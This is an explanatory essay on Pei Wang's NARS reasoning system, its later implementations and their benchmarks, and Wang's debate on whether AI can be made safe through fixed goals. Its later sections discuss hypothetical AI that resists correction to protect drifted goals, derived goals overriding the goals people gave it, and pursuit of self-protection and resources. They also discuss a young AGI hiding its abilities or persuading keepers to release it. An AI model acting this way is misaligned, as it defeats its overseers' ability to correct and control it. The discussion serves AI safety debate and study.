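Wang began the project in 1983 at Peking University and built several prototypes, each with more inference rules and a more complicated control mechanism than the last. When he wrote the chapter, he had finished first-order inference, which covers statements such as "ravens are birds", but was still developing higher-order inference, which treats whole statements as terms. Wang thought the prototypes showed that the approach was feasible, but he gave no test results.

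*The OpenNARS Implementation of the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System* (Hammer, Lofthouse and Wang, 2016) presented an open-source version of the program. *OpenNARS for Applications* (Hammer and Lofthouse, 2020) introduced a redesign for practical use, usually called ONA. Cisco, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Swedish research centre Digital Futures have funded its development, according to OpenNARS.

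ONA replaces the bag with a queue that always supplies the items with the highest priority. It also uses a different rule for forgetting concepts, based on a raw usefulness of u/(r + 1), where u is the number of times the system has used the concept and r is the time since the last use. A concept used 20 times, but not for the last 99 time steps, scores 0.2. A concept used once, just now, scores 1, so ONA forgets the older concept first.

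New input enters ONA with a priority of 1, and every conclusion gets a lower priority than the event that led to it. Without new input, all priorities fall towards zero. Hammer and Lofthouse wanted this so the system would recover after busy periods. This differs noticeably from the chapter, where an experienced NARS always has plenty of its own tasks to work on.

They tested ONA on several problems with the same settings throughout:

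- **Shapes.** A neural network described drawn shapes to ONA, which answered questions such as "What is left of the unfilled circle?" Over ten trials with 20 inputs each, it answered correctly 80% of the time within 50 inference steps.
- **The toothbrush.** ONA had to undo a screw without a screwdriver, using facts that the developers supplied about various objects. It consistently found the solution, which is to melt a toothbrush and reshape it, within 30 steps. The older OpenNARS often needed 100,000 or more.
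- **Switches.** After observing a user activate two switches, ONA activated a third by itself.
- **Pong.** Each program played the bat-and-ball game for 24 hours. OpenNARS hit the ball 2.5 times for every miss, and ONA hit it 156.6 times, although ONA's version had a ball about twice as fast.

The toothbrush and Pong results show a large improvement over OpenNARS, but the developers changed the queue, the memory and the organisation of inference together, so it is unclear from these results which change caused it.

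Hammer and Lofthouse also mention a real application, in which OpenNARS labelled regions of street-camera footage and identified jaywalkers. Separate software detected and tracked the people and vehicles, and OpenNARS reasoned about them using a little general knowledge that was not specific to any street. This is a sensible division of labour, but their paper gives no accuracy figures.

### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

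The most informative tests compare ONA with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Q-learning, a standard method from 1989, can keep a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. ONA instead learns statements of the form "if this is the situation and I do that, this outcome follows". It counts each statement's successes and failures as evidence and acts on the statement with the highest expectation for its current goal.

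In *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, Hammer (2022) gave both programs the same inputs. Each program played every game ten times, for 10,000 time steps per run.

| Test | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Share of shots that hit | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong with a "stop" action | Share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without "stop" | Share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
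| Robot in a grid | Food collected | 91 | 87 |

ONA and Q-learning performed similarly except in the first version of Pong, where the bat kept moving until the program stopped it, so the result of doing nothing depended on an earlier action. Q-learning relies on the current situation and action being enough to predict what comes next. It never learned to use "stop", while ONA did in seven of its ten runs. ONA's advantage here is real but narrow, since a designer could probably have removed the problem by adding the bat's direction to the Q-learner's input. The robot result is also less clear than it looks in the table, because Hammer writes in the discussion that Q-learning was slightly ahead at the end.

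Hammer, who developed ONA, heavily simplified the games. In Space Invaders, for example, the programs' only input was whether the enemy was to the left, to the right or aligned. He also switched off the part of ONA that reasons about categories, to keep the comparison fair. The experiment therefore tested how ONA counts evidence about its actions, but not most of the logic in Wang's chapter.

A student project, also at Stockholm University, had more mixed results. Beikmohammadi (2022), in *NARS vs. Reinforcement learning*, ran each program once on seven standard tasks, for 100,000 time steps. Q-learning did better at walking along a cliff, driving a taxi and playing Flappy Bird. ONA did better on all four versions of a task about crossing a frozen lake, including two with slippery ice, where the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time.

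Beikmohammadi suggested that different settings might have helped Q-learning on the slippery lake. The learning rate was 0.7 throughout, so the latest outcome of an action always counted for more than all earlier outcomes combined, which is a poor way to learn about chance events. ONA gives each new case less weight as evidence accumulates, and this needs no tuning for each task. A later version of the comparison, Beikmohammadi and Magnússon's *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, appeared in the proceedings of the 2023 AGI conference.

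In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format*, Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021) tested how five programs, including ONA, responded when the rules of a task changed. They trained the programs to balance a pole on a moving cart, then reversed the controls, so that "left" moved the cart right, and later restored the original controls. All five programs did much worse after the first reversal. The researchers concluded that only ONA performed about as well in the last phase as in the first, which suggests that it had kept its original knowledge.

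This is the kind of adaptation that Wang's definition emphasises, but the evidence is weak. ONA had five runs, while most of the other systems had 30. It also received the cart's position and speed in coarser categories than they did, and it had an extra action, applying no force. Eberding and colleagues report that two of the reinforcement learners reached the success threshold faster after each change, which is hard to explain if they were simply forgetting what they had learned.

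### Two papers from April 2026

Recent work has concentrated on making NARS easier to use. Its language, Narsese, is hard to read, so *DriftScript* (Brady, 2026) offers a replacement that uses English keywords and translates automatically into Narsese. The translator passed all 106 of its tests. For 12 sample programs, the reasoning engine produced the same output from the translated version as from handwritten Narsese. Neither check measured the quality of the reasoning.

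In one of Brady's examples, the engine observed the sequence "see food, grab, have food" only twice. When it next saw food and had the goal of having some, it grabbed. Brady notes that longer plans may fail, depending on the number of cycles available and the priorities of the concepts involved.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, want a language model to turn English into formal statements so that ONA can do the reasoning. To support this, they built a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, each with premises, a claim and a label of true, false or uncertain. The hardest need six to nine steps of reasoning.

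The puzzles cannot show how accurate ONA is, because Gabriel and Wang kept only those where its answer matched the label. They translated existing problems into Narsese, ran ONA on each for 20 cycles before asking the question, and did not report how many they discarded. They also trained a small language model to predict the labels directly from English and called its results encouraging, but gave no score.

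Their scoring doesn't fit well with Wang's own account of truth. It ignores confidence and counts an answer as "true" if its frequency is at least 0.5 and "false" if its frequency is at most 0.05. A statement with equal evidence for and against it would therefore count as true. The thresholds may suit these puzzles, but they discard most of what the two-number truth value was designed to express.

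Researchers have tested NARS only on simplified games, small sets of supplied facts and short puzzles, while language models converse on almost any subject, write software and have solved open problems in mathematics. NARS has had far less money and computing power, so the design might still succeed at a larger scale, but nobody has shown that it would. Its advantages are that it can learn from a handful of examples, runs on small devices, and leaves a chain of reasoning that a person can check.

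### Human "mistakes" reconsidered

Wang claims some support for NARS from psychology. He says in the chapter that the system reproduces many features of human thought, such as forgetting and changes of mind, without fitting any psychological data. He explains this by saying that people, like NARS, have to cope with insufficient knowledge and resources. He has also used the theory to argue that some famous human errors are not errors.

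In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7, and have to choose which to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The correct choices in classical logic are E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Many people choose E and 4. Wang (2021) objects in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* that psychologists call this choice a fallacy because they take classical logic as the standard of rationality.

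By the NARS definition of evidence, turning over the 4 makes sense because a vowel on the back would be positive evidence for the rule. K is irrelevant in both systems. The 7 could supply negative evidence, which matters in NARS too, so the definition explains why people choose the 4 but not why they leave out the 7. To explain that omission, Wang needs an extra assumption about how people with limited time choose which evidence to look for.

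The "Linda problem", from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, can be reinterpreted in a similar way. Linda is outspoken and concerned about discrimination. Most people judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This violates probability theory, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But NARS counts shared properties as evidence, and Linda shares more known properties with feminist bank tellers than with bank tellers in general, so a higher degree of belief that she is a feminist bank teller can be reasonable.

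Tversky and Kahneman gave a similar explanation, that people judge by resemblance. They and Wang differ mainly over whether this is a mistake. It is a mistake if the question is which description is more likely to be accurate, because a bet on "feminist bank teller" can never win when a bet on "bank teller" loses. Wang's account is more persuasive if people take the question to be about how well each description fits. These arguments are about how to judge human reasoning and don't measure how well NARS performs.

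### NARS and the AGI community

Wang has clearly influenced AGI research as an organiser. He and Goertzel edited the papers from a 2006 workshop on AGI, which led to a conference series that began in 2008. Wang co-edited several volumes of its proceedings, including the one for 2016, and he has edited the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which published the commentaries on his definition. Patrick Hammer, ONA's main developer, co-edited the 2023 proceedings. The community is small, and the 2020 conference received 60 submissions and accepted 39. OpenNARS lists a NARS tutorial and workshop for both 2019 and 2020.

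The influence of Wang's ideas is harder to trace and seems narrower. Goertzel and Pennachin acknowledged that NARS influenced Novamente, the system they describe in the next chapter of the anthology. But Novamente combined many techniques, including evolutionary programming and reinforcement learning, whereas Wang wanted a single mechanism. The system most clearly influenced by his ideas is Probabilistic Logic Networks, a rival that Goertzel developed. Hammer chose Wang's logic over that system for ONA because Wang's logic also covers goals and decisions.

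Much of the later work comes from Wang's collaborators or from people close to the AGI conferences. Brady, an independent researcher in Dublin who adapted ONA into a separate engine called DriftNARS, is a partial exception. Research on the logic also continues. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (July 2026) proposes rethinking how the logic handles goals.

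## Wang's case against making AI safe through fixed goals

NARS receives its first goals from people as input tasks and derives the rest. It adopts a derived task based on a belief that the task will help with an earlier one. But new evidence can overturn that belief, and the system cannot always work out which tasks still serve the input tasks. Wang concludes near the end of the chapter that NARS will come to act partly on "its own tasks", which began as means to the input tasks but have become more or less independent of them. He calls these tasks alienated if they grow strong enough to block the input tasks.

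Wang thinks this process can put the system "out of control", but he also considers it the source of creativity, because the system pursues goals that nobody assigned. He would credit the results to the system, since neither its designer nor its teachers determine all of its experience.

### How a goal outlives its reason

Suppose a gardening robot runs on NARS, and its owner gives it the goal of keeping seedlings healthy. It believes "daily watering leads to healthy seedlings" at (1, 0.9), based on nine units of evidence, all positive, so it derives the goal of watering every day. Then the seedlings begin to rot, which provides nine units of contrary evidence. Revision changes the belief to (0.5, 0.95), and its expectation falls from 0.95 to 0.5, so the robot no longer has any reason to think that watering helps.

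The watering goal is by now a separate task with its own priority, and revising the belief does not cancel it. If that priority stays high enough, the robot will keep watering and kill the plants it was supposed to protect.

In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang rejects the remedy of recording each derived goal's parent goal and dropping the derived goal when the parent disappears. He argues that a system short of time and memory cannot keep track of all these relations, and that a derived goal is often worth keeping after its parent has gone, since other goals may need it or the parent may return.

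NARS does have some protection, because it treats a derived goal as evidence about how desirable the outcome is rather than acting on it immediately. It combines the evidence from all the goals it has considered so far into a "desire-value", a pair of numbers that works like a truth value, and pursues only outcomes with a high desire-value. *Goal Generation and Management in NARS* (2021) gives the example of a car with two goals, to drive forward and to avoid hitting pedestrians. When someone steps into the road, the second goal supplies evidence for braking and against driving on.

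In the same way, the robot's weakened belief could lower the desire-value of watering, but only if the robot has time to reconsider it. Alienation is therefore possible but not certain. The trials of NARS on games such as Pong measured how well the program achieved the goals people gave it, but not whether derived goals displaced them, so they don't show how large the risk is.

In his online book, Wang compares alienation with "functional autonomy", the psychologist Gordon Allport's 1937 term for a human motive that continues after its original purpose has gone. People play music and games for fun, for example, whatever purpose these activities once served. Wang argues that a system could avoid alienation by deriving only goals it can prove consistent with the original ones, but that it would then be a conventional computer without intelligence.

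### Changing the rules

NARS can change its goals but not its rules of inference. In the chapter, Wang treats rewriting the rules as a last resort, for cases where ordinary learning cannot produce the same effect. He also rejects the assumption that the more radically a system can change itself, the more intelligent it is.

Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018), in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, explain part of the danger by comparison with evolution. Evolution changes the basic mechanisms of thought, but slowly, and a bad change usually kills the individual. They also observe that a program can get the same effects by changing its data as by rewriting its source code. Fixed rules are therefore a weak safeguard for NARS, because its goals are data and could change completely while every rule stayed the same.

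### The 2012 argument

Wang turned these ideas into an argument about AI safety in 2012. He presented it that April in a debate with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety. Wang made a similar case in the conference paper *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012). Muehlhauser wanted researchers to speed up safety work and slow down capabilities work, so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe.

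Wang argued against the idea that designers can make an AI safe by giving it the right goals and ensuring that it keeps them. The best-known version of this idea was AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI". In Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, Wang gave three reasons why it would not work.

1. **Experience changes goals.** Whatever goals the designers put in, the system will derive others from its beliefs, and these need not follow logically from the originals. Designers could control the outcome only by controlling all of the system's experience, which is impossible in practice.
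2. **People disagree about what to specify.** Even if a system's goals could match a specification perfectly, someone would have to write it, and humanity rarely reaches consensus on anything, let alone a subject this large.
3. **Good goals do not prevent ignorant mistakes.** A system with perfect goals can still do harm in a new situation because it does not know enough.

The third reason is the most secure, because it applies to every agent with incomplete knowledge, whether or not its goals change. But it shows only that safety can't be guaranteed. A doctor with good intentions can make fatal mistakes, but patients still have good reason to care about a doctor's intentions.

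Muehlhauser had a partial answer to the second. In the version of Friendly AI he found most promising, the system would learn human values, so nobody would have to write them out. It would then work out what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be. He admitted the project looked impossible and might be incoherent, but he thought it worth pursuing because it might be the only way to secure a good future.

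Wang also criticizes Yudkowsky's suggestion that a true AI "might remain knowably stable in its goals" through many rounds of self-modification. He replies that only an axiomatic system with unlimited resources could know the consequences of its actions accurately. But Wang confuses predicting an action's effects on the world with checking that a rewritten program contains the same goals as the old one. Such predictions are empirical and cannot be proved, while checking the program is closer to mathematics, where Wang accepts that proof is possible.

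Wang's semantics suggests a better objection. The meaning of a term in NARS changes with experience, so a goal such as "keep people safe" could have the same wording after every rewrite but still come to mean something else as the system learned more about people and safety.

They also disagreed about the order of research. Wang argued that people who do not know how to build an AGI have no chance of knowing how to make it safe. Muehlhauser answered that much of the safety work could start at once, such as finding out what humans want and how a machine could learn it. He was right about this, and the point applies to Wang's own proposal, because anyone who hopes to educate an AGI has to decide what to teach it.

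### Would an intelligent system protect its goals?

Wang objected that Muehlhauser's conclusions applied to systems like AIXI, the theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, but not to systems like NARS. Muehlhauser replied that his definition of intelligence, efficient use of resources to achieve goals, covered both. But fitting the same definition does not show that the systems behave alike, so he needed a further argument, which he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

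Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, if it still has them in the future. It therefore has a reason to prevent changes to them, whatever they are. The argument does not extend to subgoals, which Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change routinely as it learns. Muehlhauser accordingly agreed with Wang that an AGI's subgoals would change, but expected its final goals to stay the same.

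NARS does not fit this division well because it processes input goals and derived goals in the same way, and a derived goal can become dominant. Bostrom also allows for exceptions. For instance, an agent may discard part of its goals if storing or processing that part takes too many resources relative to the chance that it will ever matter. For a system that is always short of memory and time, this exception could be the normal case. In *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI* (2015), Wang and Hammer object more generally that decision theory assumes knowledge and resources that an AGI will not have.

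A weaker form of Bostrom's argument still applies. If NARS has a goal and believes that dropping it would make success less likely, it can derive a second goal of keeping the first. It would need some way to act on its own priorities, which is plausible because Wang, Liu and Dougherty describe a version with inner sensors and a concept of itself. The new goal would compete with all the others for time, so NARS might defend some of its goals some of the time, which is less stability than Muehlhauser expected.

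This is not entirely reassuring, because Wang's online book suggests that a system may eventually settle into fairly stable long-term goals, which become part of its personality. A system could drift from its designers' intentions while it was young and then protect the goals it had drifted to. Wang would then be right about the early years and Bostrom about the later ones, when the designers would have trouble correcting the system.

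### Safety researchers who expect goals to shift

Herd, Read and colleagues take the dangers of AGI more seriously than Wang does, but they support his premise. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), they warn that even an AGI with benign goals may not stay safe, because any learning can alter what it effectively pursues. They call one form of this "motivation drift". People learn to want money because it predicts other rewards, and some end up wanting it for its own sake, much as derived goals become independent in Wang's account.

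The obvious fix is to hardwire the goals and make the agent work out each time how an action would serve them. Herd and colleagues point out that this takes far more computing power than relying on learned values. Wang gives a similar reason for not tracking the origins of goals. This approach also allows "representation drift", where the goal stays the same but the agent's understanding of it changes. An agent told to make people happy might start with conventional methods, then decide as it learns more that forcing heroin on them would work better.

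Herd and colleagues suggest that the process that makes human motives drift also partly protects people from this. A Christian who helps the poor out of religious duty may lose the faith and go on helping, because helping has become valuable in itself. In Wang's terms, helping has become an alienated goal, which preserves the good behaviour after the belief behind it is gone. The process can preserve bad goals just as easily, so it helps only if the system picks up good ones first.

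They also sketch a compromise in which an agent could direct its thoughts with learned values, which take little computation to use, but evaluate its actions by predicting their results and comparing these with its current goals. This weakens Wang's claim that the only alternative to alienation is a system without intelligence. A system that lacks the time to check every goal might still check the few decisions that could do serious damage. These checks would reduce the risk but not remove it, because they would rest on fallible beliefs.

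### Self-protection and the pursuit of resources

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would develop "basic drives", such as protecting itself and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly every goal. In the 2012 paper, Wang agrees that such goals are very likely, but denies that a system will pursue them at all costs, since it has other goals to consider. He observes that everyone has some goals that would be dangerous if pursued without limit. His solution, for both people and machines, is to keep these goals from becoming dominant rather than to prevent them from forming.

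This is a reasonable reply to the idea of a machine with one overriding aim. It is less convincing for goals that are useful to almost every other goal, because the competition Wang relies on may favour them. Suppose that three of a system's goals each give "obtain more computing time" a desire-value of (1, 0.5). If their evidence does not overlap, revision combines the three into (1, 0.75), and the expected desirability rises from 0.75 to 0.875. Otherwise unrelated goals can therefore all add support for acquiring resources.

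Some goals, such as respecting other people's property, would presumably count against gathering more resources. Whether they prevailed would depend on the system's experience, which its designers control only in part. The comparison with people also has limits. Bostrom notes that an agent may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources when it has rivals of similar power or lacks the technology to get them easily. A very capable machine might avoid both of these obstacles, which ambitious people usually face.

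### Education instead of design

If experience shapes a system's goals, then the way to influence those goals is through its experience. Wang told Muehlhauser that a friendly AI would be "mainly the result of proper education, not proper design". He considers intelligence morally neutral, because the same design can lead to very different goals. He compared wanting a guaranteed safe AI to requiring parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. He expected people to learn how to teach an AGI by working with "baby AGIs", as parents learn by raising children.

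In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) develop the proposal by arguing that any practical AGI will start with little knowledge and few skills, and so will be relatively harmless. It could not yet hide its abilities or charm its keepers into releasing it, and they should easily notice if it began to improve itself radically or gather resources. Even the most dramatic forecasts, Bieger and his colleagues say, do not have a system going from harmless to a threat to humanity in a single step. They conclude that developers would have time to intervene, and should let the system develop only as far as they are comfortable with.

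The lessons would include peaceful ways to achieve goals, the risks of aggression and the value of relationships. Bieger and colleagues also doubt that a realistic AGI would want to attack humanity, because it would be busy with many goals and might regard people as partners. It would also know that it could fail and that a more powerful AI might be lying in wait.

Much of this depends on the harmless early stage, which language models have not had. Their developers train them on enormous amounts of text, including descriptions of warfare and deception, before starting to correct their behaviour. Bieger and colleagues had said that learning to read and gaining internet access could set off explosive growth, and they wanted developers to prevent such sudden gains. Their plan might still suit a system like NARS, which starts almost empty.

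Education has some of the same problems that Wang finds in design. People who cannot agree on what goals to program will not easily agree on what to teach, and later experience can undo a lesson. Wang accepts that education cannot guarantee safety. Its advantage is that teachers can adjust to how the system responds, while a designer who relies on fixed goals has to get them right in advance. Teachers keep this advantage only as long as they can understand and correct the system.

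### If it cannot be made safe, why build it?

The dialogue appeared on the forum LessWrong, where one reader accepted Wang's comparison with children but drew the opposite conclusion. The reader wrote that people are terrible at educating children, and that an AGI would lack the familiar drives and physical limits that make most humans predictable. If Wang was right, the reader argued, that was a reason to doubt that safety research could succeed, but no reason to keep funding capabilities research. Another reader replied that most children grow up to be average people, not supervillains. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with "significantly superhuman power".

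Muehlhauser had made a similar point in the dialogue. Wang had written that only more research on all related topics could bring greater safety, and Muehlhauser asked whether that included research on making bird flu deadlier. Wang did not address the comparison and answered that nobody yet had the evidence or arguments to ask others to slow down. He had already said that banning research because of imaginary risks does as much damage as risky research. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to slow down. But Wang himself holds that an AGI's goals will change and that nobody can guarantee its safety, which is part of the case they need to make.

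His best answer, given later, was to dispute how powerful such a system would be. Wang, Liu and Dougherty define intelligence as the rate at which a system's problem-solving ability grows, not the ability itself. They expect an AGI such as NARS to improve steadily and without limit, but see no evidence that anyone could build a system whose learning rate also grows exponentially. They suspect that intelligence in this sense cannot rise far above the human level. They therefore reject the "singularity", a point after which machines become incomprehensible and uncontrollable, and expect that people will still understand in principle how an AGI works.

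This answers the fear of a sudden intelligence explosion better than it answers the readers' objections. Wang, Liu and Dougherty accept that an AGI's overall problem-solving ability could grow far beyond any human's, and that a derived goal can suppress the goal it came from. People could not predict the system's goals just from understanding how it learns, because those goals also depend on its experience.
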